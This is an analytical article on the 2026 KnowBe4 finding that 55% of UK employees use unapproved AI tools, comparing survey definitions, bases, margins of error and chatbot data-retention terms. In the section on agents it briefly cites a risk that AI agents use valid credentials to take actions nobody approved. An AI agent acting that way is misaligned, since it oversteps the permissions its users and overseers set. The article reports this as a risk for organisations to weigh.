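# The 2026 finding that more than half of UK employees use unapproved AI tools at work

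## What counts as an unapproved AI tool at work

In a 2026 survey by KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, 55% of UK employees admitted to using AI tools at work without their employer's approval. KnowBe4 announced the result on 30 June in *Over Half of British Employees Are Currently Using 'Unapproved' AI Tools* (2026), and TechRadar reported it on 3 July in *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work*.

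An AI tool here is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which writes answers to text that a worker types or pastes in. The tool is unapproved if the employer has not cleared it for the worker's particular use. UK surveys have defined unapproved use differently and produced very different figures. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of employees had at some time used "unapproved consumer AI tools". The consulting firm Deloitte counted the use of tools that the employer has banned or would disapprove of, and found it among almost one worker in ten, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). The surveys were also months apart and used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

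The industry usually calls this practice shadow AI, a term derived from shadow IT, which researchers have written about for more than a decade. Shadow IT is any hardware, software or service that employees use without formal approval from the IT department. Canale and Soulis (2026) review the literature on it in *Detecting Shadow AI*. Departments mostly turned to shadow IT because they needed a tool sooner than central IT could supply it, and cloud services and personal devices made one easy to get. A systematic review of 107 studies concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT there is. A study of 27 shadow IT systems found that organisations phased some out, replaced others, and kept others under the management of IT or the business unit, so a tool that starts out unapproved can later be approved.

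Writers on shadow AI disagree on whether the use has to be hidden. TechRadar took KnowBe4 to mean any unapproved use, concealed or not. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise applies the term to AI outside an organisation's approved systems and processes, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. *Shadow AI* (2026), a briefing from the law firm CMS, applies the term to use without the employer's "knowledge, approval, or oversight", which implies secrecy. The choice of definition affects the count. In a survey described in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 57% of employees who used shadow AI said their direct managers knew about it. Many of them would count under KnowBe4's definition but not under one that requires concealment from the employer.

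### Four situations behind one answer

Workers who say they use unapproved tools may be in any of four situations, which surveys commonly combine into one total.

The clearest case is a tool the employer has banned, either by name or as part of a ban on all chatbots, perhaps with the sites blocked as well. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, which its representative credited to early and comprehensive blocking. Even a survey that mentions bans may not measure them separately. Deloitte's wording combines bans, which are set by the employer, with disapproval, which workers often have to guess at. Reported use of "banned" tools is not always low, either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and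 similar tools secretly*, covered a poll by the software company PagerDuty that ran under a headline about two-thirds of office workers secretly using banned tools.

Probably more often, nobody has decided anything about the tool. If an employer keeps a list of approved products, any tool not on it is unapproved by default, including one released last week. The NCSC expects shadow AI to persist partly because staff take up new services faster than organisations can assess them. The list can also become outdated without the worker doing anything. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe AI features that arrive inside other software without ever being assessed by the organisation, so a person who opens a familiar program may be using AI that no one has approved.

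CMS notes that shadow AI often occurs where employers have no AI policy. An employee at such a workplace who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a letter has broken no AI rule, but can truthfully say that the employer never approved the tool. Journal of Accountancy quotes a warning that in this "gray zone", where managers ignore AI use and there is no clear policy, employees assume that any tool that gets the job done is fine.

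Workers may also be unaware that their company has a policy. KnowBe4 ran an earlier survey in Germany, South Africa, the Netherlands, France, the UK and the US. On average, 60.2% of employees used AI tools at work and 18.5% knew of their company's policy on it, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *KnowBe4 research uncovers disconnect between workplace AI adoption and policy awareness* (2025). The other 81.5% presumably includes both people whose company has no policy and people who haven't heard of the one it has. An employer would want to know which group is larger, because telling staff about an existing rule is much easier than enforcing one they have chosen to ignore.

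All of this depends on how many workers have an approved tool. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports a Gallup poll in which 47% of US employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier. One in five did not know whether it had. Slightly more employees used AI in their own role (52%) than said their organisation had integrated it. Of all employees, 30% used AI in their role at least a few times a week, and 15% did so daily.

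Subtracting 47 from 52 does not give the share of shadow AI, because an organisation can integrate AI in one department and provide none to the rest of its staff, or permit a chatbot without integrating anything. The more useful figure here is the one in five who do not know whether their employer has AI tools. They can hardly know which tools it has approved, so the answers to any survey about unapproved tools must include some guesswork. An American poll cannot establish whether the share is similar in Britain.

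### The same spreadsheet in two accounts

Whether an AI tool counts as unapproved can depend on the worker's account as well as the product. A worker sets up a personal account privately, whether free or paid, while a company account is covered by a contract between the employer and the AI company. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the security company BlackFog, in which about 34% said they used free versions of tools that their company had approved. Whether these people would report using an "unapproved tool" depends on whether they take "tool" to mean the brand or the account.

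Suppose a worker at a retailer has a spreadsheet of customers' names, email addresses and past orders, and wants a chatbot to pick out the customers who have stopped buying. The worker pastes the rows into ChatGPT through a personal account.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now stores the rows as part of a chat on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. The chat stays in the account until the worker deletes it. If the worker uploads the spreadsheet as a file, ChatGPT can save a separate copy. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting the chat does not delete that copy.

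OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, including the paid ones, are set by default to allow training, the process by which a company uses text to improve its models. The worker can switch this off, but the opt-out covers only new conversations, so it gives no assurance about a customer list pasted earlier. CMS warns that data used in training could turn up in answers to other users, though this seems fairly unlikely for any single table. The more immediate problem is that OpenAI now holds the customers' details under terms the employer never agreed to, while UK data protection law, as CMS points out, still holds the employer responsible for how staff process personal data.

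If the worker deletes the chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Exceptions apply to chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and to those it must keep for security or legal reasons. During its lawsuit with The New York Times, for example, OpenAI had to explain to users how a court order affected their data, including deleted chats.

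The employer can't see the chat through OpenAI because it has no administrator's login for a personal account, and it has no contractual right to retrieve the chat or have it erased. It may find traces on its own laptops and networks, but a worker who changes jobs will still have the customer list in their chat history.

Terms for personal accounts differ between AI companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses personal chats for training if the user allows it, and it may also use chats that its systems flag for safety review. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes from training any raw content that Claude reads through a connection to a service such as Google Drive, but the same content becomes eligible if someone copies it into the conversation. This distinction matters for the example because pasting gives the content less protection. If the user has allowed training,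 Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* permits storage in de-identified form for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of training runs already in progress or models already trained.

Suppose the worker pastes the same rows through a company account. The text still leaves the employer and reaches the AI company, but the employer now sets the terms. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and employers on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan decide how long it keeps their data. Anthropic describes the customer in such a contract as the "controller" of the data and itself as the "processor". In data protection law, this means that the employer decides what happens to the data and Anthropic acts on its instructions. Anthropic does not train on that data unless the customer joins a programme for that purpose.

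An enterprise account may well store data longer than a personal one. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, the company keeps data indefinitely unless the employer sets a retention period, which must be at least 30 days. The period for each chat runs from its last activity, and opening the chat restarts it. A worker who deletes a personal chat the same afternoon could therefore leave less data behind than an employer that never sets a retention period.

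How much the employer can see depends on the plan:

- On ChatGPT Enterprise, an employer can retrieve logs of conversations, and OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* makes clear that these include chats the worker has locked with a PIN. OpenAI holds the logs for only 30 days, so an employer that wants a longer record has to keep downloading them.
- On the ChatGPT Business plan the exclusion from training also applies, but according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* administrators do not automatically see members' chats, and the plan has no data export.
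- On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the employer's designated owner can request an export that may contain conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns, as set out in Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*.

A company account does not make every use approved. An employer can allow staff to draft letters with ChatGPT but forbid them to put customer records into it. A worker who does so through a company account is using an approved tool in an unapproved way, and a survey question about "unapproved tools" would probably miss this person.

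### Chatbots and agents

In the example, the worker decides what to paste. With an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps by itself, the software can make that choice. Canale and Soulis count a program as an agent if it connects to a language model, has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a web browser or access to the file system, and runs a loop between the two. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step.

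An AI agent with access to mail and files can be asked to win back lapsed customers. It can search the mailbox, find the spreadsheet on a shared drive, pick out the rows, and write to the people on them, and the worker may never open the file. Some agents can also act without a new request each time. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace can create tasks that start when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. These tasks run with the member's own access to those services, so their requests to a mail server or file store look like those of a legitimate user. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Spotlight* (2026) lists among the risks of agents that they can use valid credentials to take actions nobody approved.

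Agents are also hard to cover with an approved list. The definition Canale and Soulis use includes commercial coding assistants, but it also includes a script of a few dozen lines that an employee wrote or had another agent write. Such a script has no installer and no product name to list. Even when an agent is a named product, approving it as a chatbot does little to settle whether it should read the company's email, so the employer has to approve its permissions as well.

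The survey figures so far probably describe mostly chatbot use. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues conducted interviews between December 2025 and April 2026. Their interviewees described staff typing into public chatbots, and the interviews produced no evidence of AI agents being used at work. However, the interviewees were mainly senior managers, who could report only what they had noticed.

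## The KnowBe4 survey behind the headline

KnowBe4 announced the 55% in a UK press release on 30 June 2026, and TechRadar's article followed three days later. The figure comes from an international survey, whose worldwide results KnowBe4 (2026) had summarised in a press release on 20 May. The company's global report, *From Agentic Risk to Human Wins* (2026), contains those results. KnowBe4 also broke the data down by country in datasheets, which are two-page marketing summaries. The British one, *From Agentic Risk to Human Wins Report*, has ten UK percentages.

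Vanson Bourne, a market research company that specialises in technology, surveyed 4,000 people at organisations with 250 or more staff. The respondents were 800 security decision-makers, the managers responsible for an organisation's computer security, and 3,200 other employees. KnowBe4's Japanese datasheet, *エージェンティックAIのリスクを「人間の強み」へ*, adds that the respondents came from 13 countries and territories and that the 3,200 employees had no security role. The two groups answered partly different questions, so some of the published UK figures describe what employees do and others describe what managers believe about their organisation.

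The employees worked in a wide range of industries, with just over a third in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, manufacturing, government or education. The survey left out everyone at organisations with fewer than 250 staff, so a headline about "British employees" is too broad. The result could differ at small firms, where there may be nobody responsible for approving software.

KnowBe4 has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells security training, simulated attacks that test staff, protection for workplace messaging, and software that secures AI agents, and it lists shadow AI among the threats its products combat. *Shadow AI Is Not Shadow IT With a Better Marketing Budget* (Malik, 2026), published on the company's blog the day after the UK release, cites the survey and ends with an advertisement for KnowBe4's Agent Risk Manager, a product for monitoring and controlling AI agents. This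 interest is a reason to compare each claim with the survey question behind it, though it doesn't make Vanson Bourne's numbers wrong. Readers can do this for many of the worldwide figures, because KnowBe4 printed the question and the base (the group from which a percentage is calculated) beside the result.

### Looking for the 55% in the published results

This comparison is not possible for the 55%. The global report, the UK datasheet and TechRadar's article do not give the question, the base or the number of UK respondents behind the figure, and the datasheet does not include the figure itself. It is therefore unclear whether the 55% refers to all UK employees in the survey or only to those who use AI, and whether a single use was enough to count.

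The nearest result with a published question is worldwide. KnowBe4 asked the 2,637 employees who use AI tools at work which of four statements best described them:

- 59% use only tools that their organisation provides or makes available.
- 27% mostly use those tools but occasionally use ones they find themselves.
- 10% mainly use tools they find themselves.
- 4% are not sure which tools their organisation officially provides or supports.

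Altogether, 37% of AI users (27% plus 10%) find at least some of their own tools. The results for this question exclude 563 of the 3,200 employees surveyed, so the 37% is about 976 people, or 30% of the full sample. The 30% is only a rough guide to unapproved use, because an employer may have approved a tool that a worker found, and a tool that a manager hands out may never have been approved.

A worldwide figure of 30% does not rule out 55% in Britain. If 300 of the 3,200 employees were British and 165 of them (55%) used tools they had found themselves, the total would still be 30% if about 27% of the other 2,900 did the same.

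The UK datasheet is much harder to reconcile with the headline. It reports that 21% of UK employees "don't always use official corporate AI tools provided by their organisation". Anyone who uses an unapproved tool even occasionally would seem to belong in that group, yet the headline figure is 55%. Both figures could still be correct. The 21% may exclude workers whose employers provide no AI tools. The 55% may be a share of a smaller group, such as employees who find the official tools inadequate, or it may come from a question that covered more than current use.

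KnowBe4 does have a result of that looser kind. Its global report says that over a third of employees commonly source their own agentic AI tools "where official options are unavailable or restrictive", but it doesn't give the survey question or say which respondents the figure covers. A result about what people do in those cases does not establish how often they occur or why people turn to other tools in general. Malik, however, writes that the survey confirmed people do so because official tools are too slow, restricted or stripped down.

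Results from other countries give some idea of how the wording shifted. KnowBe4 gave its datasheets on Australia and New Zealand, South Africa and Germany the same title as the British one, and called the Dutch one *Van Agentic Risk naar Human Wins*. Tarre's news report *AI use outpaces governance in Australia & New Zealand* (2026) and an IT-Online article on South Africa cover the same survey.

| Place | Share of employees | What the figure describes | Source |
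|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 37% of AI users | Find at least some of their AI tools themselves | KnowBe4 |
| Worldwide | 34% | Use tools other than the official ones | KnowBe4 |
| UK | 55% | Use unapproved AI tools | TechRadar |
| UK | 21% | Do not always use the official tools | KnowBe4 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 59% | Commonly source their own agentic tools when approved ones are unavailable or too restrictive | Tarre |
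| Australia | 59% | Admit to using unapproved tools outside policy | KnowBe4 |
| South Africa | 35% | Commonly source their own agentic tools where options are unavailable or restrictive | IT-Online |
| South Africa | 37% | Will source their own tools if official ones are restricted or too slow | KnowBe4 |
| Germany | 37% | Will look for their own tools if official ones are restricted or too slow | KnowBe4 |
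| Japan | 28% | Use tools other than the official ones | KnowBe4 |
| Netherlands | 27% | Use their own tools when approved ones are missing or too restrictive | KnowBe4 |

The descriptions mix what people do now with what they would do, so the countries can't be ranked reliably. South Africa has two different percentages for what looks like the same finding. The 34% in the Japanese datasheet may include the 4% of AI users who were unsure which tools were official. Adding them to the 37% gives 41% of AI users, or 34% of all employees. The match could be chance, but if it isn't, the 34% includes people who may use only official tools.

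Most of the figures lie between 21% and 37%. The exceptions are 55% for Britain and 59% for Australia and New Zealand. KnowBe4's material contains conflicting accounts of what the 59% measured. Tarre first gives it as the share of employees who commonly source their own tools, and later in the same article as the share who said that unauthorised software and AI applications had become a problem. In the datasheet, KnowBe4 gives it as the share of workers who "admit to using unapproved tools outside policy", and adds that 57% intentionally use workarounds to bypass security controls for productivity.

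Both phrases in the datasheet closely follow answer options from a question KnowBe4 asked security decision-makers about which types of behaviour had had the greatest impact on their organisation's security: "use of unapproved software, apps or AI tools outside policy" and "intentional workarounds to bypass security controls for productivity". Employees seem to have been asked a similar question about the main causes of risk, because the global report gives the share who named phishing emails as one (59%). The Australian figure may therefore be the share of workers who consider unapproved tools a risk, whether or not they have used them.

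If the British 55% came from the same question, the headline presented an opinion as an admission of using unapproved tools. No published document shows that the figure came from that question. It is also possible that Vanson Bourne asked Australian employees several questions and got 59% more than once.

The global report contains a 55% figure on a different subject, the share of all 3,200 employees who agreed that time pressure or distractions can lead them to make a security mistake even when they know the safe action. There is no evidence that this figure was used in the UK release by mistake. The British result on that question was 47%, so KnowBe4 would have had to confuse both the question and the country. A survey with dozens of percentages could easily produce 55% twice by chance.

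The 21% figure is also incompletely documented, since the datasheet gives neither its base nor the number of respondents. But its wording is close to that of a question KnowBe4 has published, and it is in line with the results from most other countries. Until KnowBe4 publishes the question behind the 55% headline, the 21% is the better-supported estimate of how many UK employees at larger organisations use AI tools their employer doesn't provide.

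### How the wording of the managers' answers changed

The security decision-makers' answers show how far the publicity can drift from a survey question, because here both the question and the later wording are available. In its May press release KnowBe4 wrote that "a staggering 52% of organizations report their use of AI is unapproved or ungoverned". It had asked the 800 decision-makers to choose the best description of their organisation's use of AI:

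| Description chosen | Share of decision-makers |
|---|---|
| Formally approved and governed | 48% |
| Formally approved, but governance is limited or unclear | 37% |
| Used without official approval in at least some areas | 11% |
| Used without official approval in a few or limited areas | 3% |
| Known to be in use, but unclear how | 1% |
| Not currently used | 1% |

The 52% is evidently the sum of 37, 11, 3 and 1. About seven in ten of the organisations in that 52% have formally approved their use of AI but lack clear or complete governance. An organisation that licenses a chatbot for all its staff but hasn't decided who checks its use would be in this group. Only 14% of the decision-makers chose a description in which people use AI without official approval.

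That 14% is probably lower than the share of organisations with any unapproved use. Managers can report only what they know, and each had to pick one description for a whole organisation. A manager whose company had approved a chatbot, but where a few teams used something else, could reasonably have chosen either of the first two answers.

KnowBe4 makes a stronger claim in the UK datasheet than in the press release. It writes that 51% of British leaders admit that AI use in their organisation "is entirely unapproved or lacks formal corporate governance". None of the six answer options described AI use as entirely unapproved. The strongest was use without approval "in at least some areas". In the German datasheet, KnowBe4 changes the "or" to "neither ... nor", writing that 48% of leaders admit their AI use is neither approved nor subject to formal governance. If the German answers were at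 all like the worldwide ones, most of those leaders had said that their AI use was formally approved. The Dutch version is much closer to the question, with KnowBe4 writing that 50% of organisations have no clear governance of AI use.

KnowBe4's advisers also presented a share of organisations as a share of AI use. After the South African result came out at 64%, one of them warned in IT-Online against leaving "more than half (64%) of your corporate AI usage ungoverned". The 64% is the proportion of decision-makers who chose something other than the first description, and the survey did not measure how much of any organisation's AI use was ungoverned.

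A second UK figure, 58%, has changed in a similar way. The datasheet presents it as the share of UK decision-makers who report that unsanctioned software and "rogue AI applications" have "directly degraded or actively compromised their security posture" in the past 12 months. KnowBe4 had asked a milder question about which types of human behaviour had the greatest impact on the organisation's cybersecurity. Respondents could evidently choose several, since the worldwide results for the six options add up to 291%, an average of about three choices per person.

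Worldwide, 51% of decision-makers ticked the option on unapproved tools. They were saying that the use of such tools mattered more than some other kinds of behaviour, not necessarily that an attack had succeeded or data had leaked. The option also covered unapproved software and apps of every sort, so a manager worried about staff using private file-sharing accounts would have ticked it too. Malik describes the 51% as leaders who believe that "Shadow AI" has had a great impact, and doesn't mention the other software.

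The breadth of that option may help explain why 51% of decision-makers worldwide chose it when only 14% reported AI use without official approval. Respondents could also give several answers about the past year to one question, but only a single description of the present to the other.

The UK datasheet also attributes "up to 41% of all security incidents" to everyday slips. The 41% is probably the share of British decision-makers who named accidental mistakes as one of the behaviours with the greatest impact, since the global report gives that measure (58% worldwide) and has no count of incidents. If so, the figure doesn't show what share of incidents mistakes cause.

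KnowBe4 seems to have written some of these sentences once and changed the number for each country. The UK datasheet says that "only 84%" of security leaders feel resilient enough to survive unexpected AI threats, and the German one says that only 94% do. "Only" makes little sense with either figure. The wording of a regional release is therefore weak evidence of what Vanson Bourne asked, though none of this proves that the 55% is wrong.

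### How precise a UK figure could be

Even with a clear question, a survey result is an estimate. The usual margin of error shows how far it is likely to be from the true figure purely because the pollster questioned some people and not others. For a percentage *p* (written as a fraction) and a sample of *n* people, the margin at the customary 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

The number of UK respondents is missing, but the other samples give a rough idea of it. The survey had 1,400 respondents across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including employees in the UK, Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa. If those were the only countries and the split was even, each had about 350. The Japanese sample had 300 employees, and Australia and New Zealand had 200 combined.

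With a sample of 300 people, a result of 55% would have a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 300) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. The range would be about 49% to 61%, so the headline's "over half" would be likely but not certain.

The margin of error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. It would be 6.9 points with 200 people, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. If the 55% referred only to AI users, and they made up the same share of a 300-person sample as they did worldwide, the margin would be 6.2 points, based on about 247 people. All of these margins are much smaller than the 34-point gap between the 55% and the 21%, so sampling error can't explain it. The gap must come from the questions, the groups each percentage covers, or a mistake.

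The formula assumes that the pollster picked people at random from all UK employees at organisations with 250 or more staff. Commercial pollsters rarely do this. Most use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. KnowBe4 gives the sample size, regions, industries and minimum employer size, but doesn't explain how Vanson Bourne found the respondents. They probably came from a panel, but this is not confirmed.

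People who join a survey panel may differ from their colleagues in ways that affect the answer. They are presumably comfortable with online accounts and might be quicker to try a new chatbot. A pollster can set quotas for region or industry, but this does not help if the volunteers within each industry are unusually keen on technology. Nor does a larger sample, since a survey of ten thousand unrepresentative volunteers could be wrong by fifteen percentage points even with a nominal margin of error of about one point.

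Such a tilt may show in the share of employees who use AI, which was 82% in KnowBe4's worldwide sample and 52% in Gallup's poll of US employees. The polls differ in countries, wording and size of employer, so the tilt may account for only part of the difference, or none of it. But a tilt would affect any figure expressed as a share of all employees. If 52% of employees used AI instead of 82%, and 37% of those users still found some of their own tools, the share of all employees who did so would be 19%, not 30%.

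The survey could also undercount unapproved use, because workers who break a company rule may not want to admit it, even in a survey that promises anonymity. The margin of error does not account for this, and KnowBe4's published results do not indicate how large the effect might be.

### The other UK figures

TechRadar also reports that one in ten UK employees knowingly share sensitive information. Sharing such information is closer to harm than using an unapproved tool, since a worker can ask a personal chatbot to explain a spreadsheet formula without exposing anything. The article doesn't give the survey question behind this figure either, so respondents may have been thinking of personal accounts, company accounts or both. With 300 respondents, the margin of error would give a range of roughly 7% to 13%.

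In the Netherlands, KnowBe4 found that 81% of employees knew that AI tools may store or use what they type in ways that expose sensitive company information, which is consistent with the word "knowingly". If awareness is similar in Britain, many employees who share such information already know the risk, and reminding them again would probably change little.

Two further figures in TechRadar's article concern organisations and presumably come from the security decision-makers. One is that 16% judged their organisation effective at managing the safe use of AI. The UK release seems to give the other half of this result: 85% of British decision-makers said that "improvement is needed" to keep AI tools and agents within the organisation's security policies. The two figures add up to 101%, which can happen when both halves of a result are rounded. If they do come from the same question, the 16%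 are those who saw no need for improvement, and the 85% include managers who think things are going fairly well. This would also make it easier to understand how 84% of UK security leaders could feel resilient enough to survive unexpected AI threats.

The remaining figure, 19%, is the share of UK organisations with AI agents working under limited human oversight. The UK datasheet puts the share with autonomous agents at 48%. In the global report, 58% of organisations that use AI have agents acting by themselves in several workflows, and that total includes the 17% where oversight is limited. If KnowBe4 counted the British answers in the same way, about two in five UK organisations with autonomous agents have limited oversight of them, compared with three in ten worldwide.

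The comparison is weak, however, because the number of British decision-makers was probably small. Japan had 75, and so did Australia and New Zealand. If Britain also had 75, 19% would be about 14 people, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way, so the true British figure could easily match the worldwide 17%. The margin would be about 11 points for the 58% who named unapproved software and AI tools as having a major impact.

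## Other surveys of workers and managers

In other companies' polls, the share of workers who use unapproved AI tools ranges from about one in ten to three-quarters. The lowest figure is from Deloitte's 2026 UK survey, in which almost one in ten workers had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal. The highest is from a May 2026 poll by the careers website Resume Now, in which 76% of employees had used "personally sourced" AI tools for work, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

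Several results are close to a half. BlackFog found that 49% of employees at larger British and American companies used unapproved AI tools, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). HCAMag quotes a senior vice president at Okta, which sells software for managing logins, who put the share at 52%. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports a finding by the office-technology company Ricoh that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. PagerDuty asked a much stricter question and found that two in three office professionals had used AI tools at work while knowing that company policy did not permit them, according to TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*.

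Two further surveys base their percentages on narrower groups. Salesforce's *More than Half of Global Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools* describes a 2023 poll of employees in general, but its figure for unapproved use is a share of those who used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Deloitte's *Trust ID Workforce AI Report Q4 2025* (2025), part of a separate series on workers' trust in AI, has a figure for workers whose employers make generative AI available.

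| Sponsor and date | Respondents | What the figure counts | Base | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte UK, May–June 2026 | 25,000 UK workers | Have used a tool the employer has banned or would disapprove of | All workers | Almost 10% | Claims Journal |
| Deloitte Trust ID, Aug–Oct 2025 | About 37,000 workers | Use unapproved generative AI | Workers with generative AI available at work | 37% | Deloitte |
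| BlackFog, published Jan 2026 | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with over 500 staff | Use AI tools the employer has not approved | All respondents | 49% | SecurityBrief UK |
| Ricoh, published Oct 2026 | Workers | Use unapproved tools every month | Workers | Half | Hale |
| Salesforce, Oct 2023 | Over 14,000 full-time employees in 14 countries | Use generative AI without formal approval | Users of generative AI | Over half | Salesforce |
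| Okta, reported 2026 | Workers | Use AI tools the employer has not approved | Workers | 52% | HCAMag |
| PagerDuty, published June 2026 | Office professionals | Have used AI tools knowing that policy did not permit it | Office professionals | Two-thirds | TechRadar |
| Microsoft, Oct 2025 | 2,003 UK employees | Have ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | Employees | 71% | Microsoft |
| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | Have used personally sourced AI tools for work | Employees | 76% | HCAMag |

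Few of these rows count the same thing, so most of the figures could be correct at once. Where two rows do count the same thing but their figures differ, wording can't be the whole explanation.

### Deloitte and Microsoft in the UK

Deloitte and Microsoft polled workers in the same country about eight months apart, and Deloitte got almost 10% while Microsoft got 71%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The pollster Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees for Microsoft, so the margin of error around 71% is about 2 points. Ipsos surveyed 25,000 people for Deloitte, according to ITHome's Chinese summary of a Reuters report (2026), so the margin around 10% is less than half a point.

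Some of the gap exists because the polls asked different questions. Someone who uses the free version of ChatGPT at a company without an AI policy probably counts in Microsoft's poll, but counts in Deloitte's only if the employer would disapprove.

Deloitte's survey also contains looser measures. TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* reports that nearly a third of generative AI users use it without their employer's knowledge. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*, gives the figure as 31% and adds that 46% use free tools, 34% use external tools their employer pays for, and 17% use in-house tools. Since 63% of Deloitte's respondents had used generative AI for work, the 31% comes to about 20% of all workers. If the 46% is also a share of AI users, which seems likely, it comes to 29% of all workers. The result for the same 25,000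 people is therefore 10%, 20% or 29%, depending on whether one counts disapproval, secrecy or free tools.

That is still well below 71%, and differences in wording cannot account for the gap. Deloitte's 63% includes everyone who had ever used generative AI for work, with or without approval, yet it is smaller than Microsoft's figure for unapproved use alone. The gap is harder to explain because Deloitte's poll came later. People who had used an AI tool by October 2025 had still used one by the following June, so the total should have risen.

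The two samples may have been very different, or Microsoft's 71% may be a share of a smaller group than "UK employees". If it were a share of AI users, and 63% of employees used AI, it would come to 45% of employees. Microsoft's announcement gives the sample size and quotas but not the question, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Microsoft's respondents may also have understood "AI" more broadly than Deloitte's did. Someone who reads the AI summary above search results might say they had used a consumer AI tool but not that they had used generative AI for work.

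Microsoft's sample had at least 500 people from businesses with 250 or more staff, 500 from the public sector, and 100 each from finance, retail, education, and health and social care. These quotas don't help much here because they control where people work but not how keen they are on AI. Of the employees, 36% agreed that they "didn't know where to start with AI". Added to the 71%, this makes 107%, so at least 7% must be in both groups if the two figures have the same base. Those employees may have tried an unapproved tool only once.

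Microsoft writes that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved tools and 51% "continue to do so every week". This could mean 51% of all employees or 51% of the 71%. On the second reading, only 36% of employees use unapproved tools weekly, which would fit much better with Deloitte's finding that almost half of workers use generative AI of any kind that often. Nearly a quarter use it daily, according to ITHome's account of the Deloitte survey. Microsoft's 71% would also be a poor guide to whether employers are getting unapproved use under control, because it includes anyone who has ever used an unapproved tool, even a worker who pasted one email into ChatGPT in 2023 and has used only the company's chatbot since.

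Bloomberg's article on the Deloitte survey, which Claims Journal republished, describes the 71% simply as Microsoft's "unauthorized AI figure". A reader would think the two results measure the same thing.

### Hidden use of approved tools

Deloitte's survey also gives some idea of how much secrecy and lack of approval overlap. EconoTimes' *Deloitte Estimates UK Workers Spend £1 Billion a Year* reports that 3,562 respondents had personally paid for an AI tool for work or used one that might not be approved. They made up 14% of the full sample and about 23% of the roughly 15,750 people who had used generative AI for work.

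More people used AI without their employer's knowledge. At 31% of AI users, they would number about 4,880, so at least 1,300 of them were outside the group of 3,562 and had neither paid for the tool nor thought it might be unapproved. Presumably many used a chatbot the company allows and didn't mention it. If Deloitte put both questions to all AI users, as this calculation assumes, at least a quarter of the hidden use in its survey involved tools that no definition based on approval would include.

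The same group may explain the heading "Nearly a Quarter of U.K. Workers Use Unsanctioned AI Tools" in Bloomberg's article, which gives a figure more than double the one in ten in the article's first sentence. The heading would match the 23% if someone had mistaken it for a share of all workers instead of AI users. It would then also include people who pay for a tool their employer is happy with. The article doesn't define the heading's figure, so this is a guess.

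Deloitte's human capital research (2026) found that 44% of UK workers had used AI to automate part of their job, "often without their employer's knowledge". Deloitte gives no number for "often", so 44% is only an upper limit on the share who did so without their employer knowing.

### How a percentage loses its base

The most common mistake in reports of these polls is to present a percentage of AI users as a percentage of workers. In Salesforce's poll, for example, YouGov surveyed over 14,000 full-time employees online in 14 countries between 18 and 31 October 2023. Of these, 28% used generative AI at work, and over half of those users did so without their employer's formal approval.

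Out of every 1,000 workers, then, 280 used generative AI and a little more than 140 of them lacked approval. The share of all workers is

share of AI users × share of workers who use AI,

or just over 0.5 × 0.28, which is a little above 14%. Salesforce kept the base in its headline with the single word "adopters". An editor who changes the word to "workers" makes the figure 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6, times too high.

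The error is larger when fewer people use AI. It would inflate a figure only 1.6 times with Deloitte's 63%, and would make little difference in BlackFog's sample, where 86% used AI at least weekly. Old polls therefore need the most care, and readers are also most likely to encounter them second-hand.

Some reports of a 2024 Deloitte survey misstated its findings. The law firm Lewis Silkin's note *Trust in generative AI* (2024) correctly reported that 31% of UK employees who use generative AI for work had access to tools they paid for themselves. About a quarter of employees used it for work at the time, according to the technology news site Digit, so those paying were about 8% of employees. That 8% would include anyone who bought a ChatGPT subscription with their manager's approval. But Digit also wrote that 31% of UK employees use publicly available tools their employer hasn't authorised.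 This applied the figure to all employees instead of only those using AI, and replaced paying for a tool with using it without authorisation. Startups Magazine's *Nearly half of UK employees use unauthorised AI tools* later combined the two versions, reporting that nearly one-third of workers both paid for tools and used them without authorisation.

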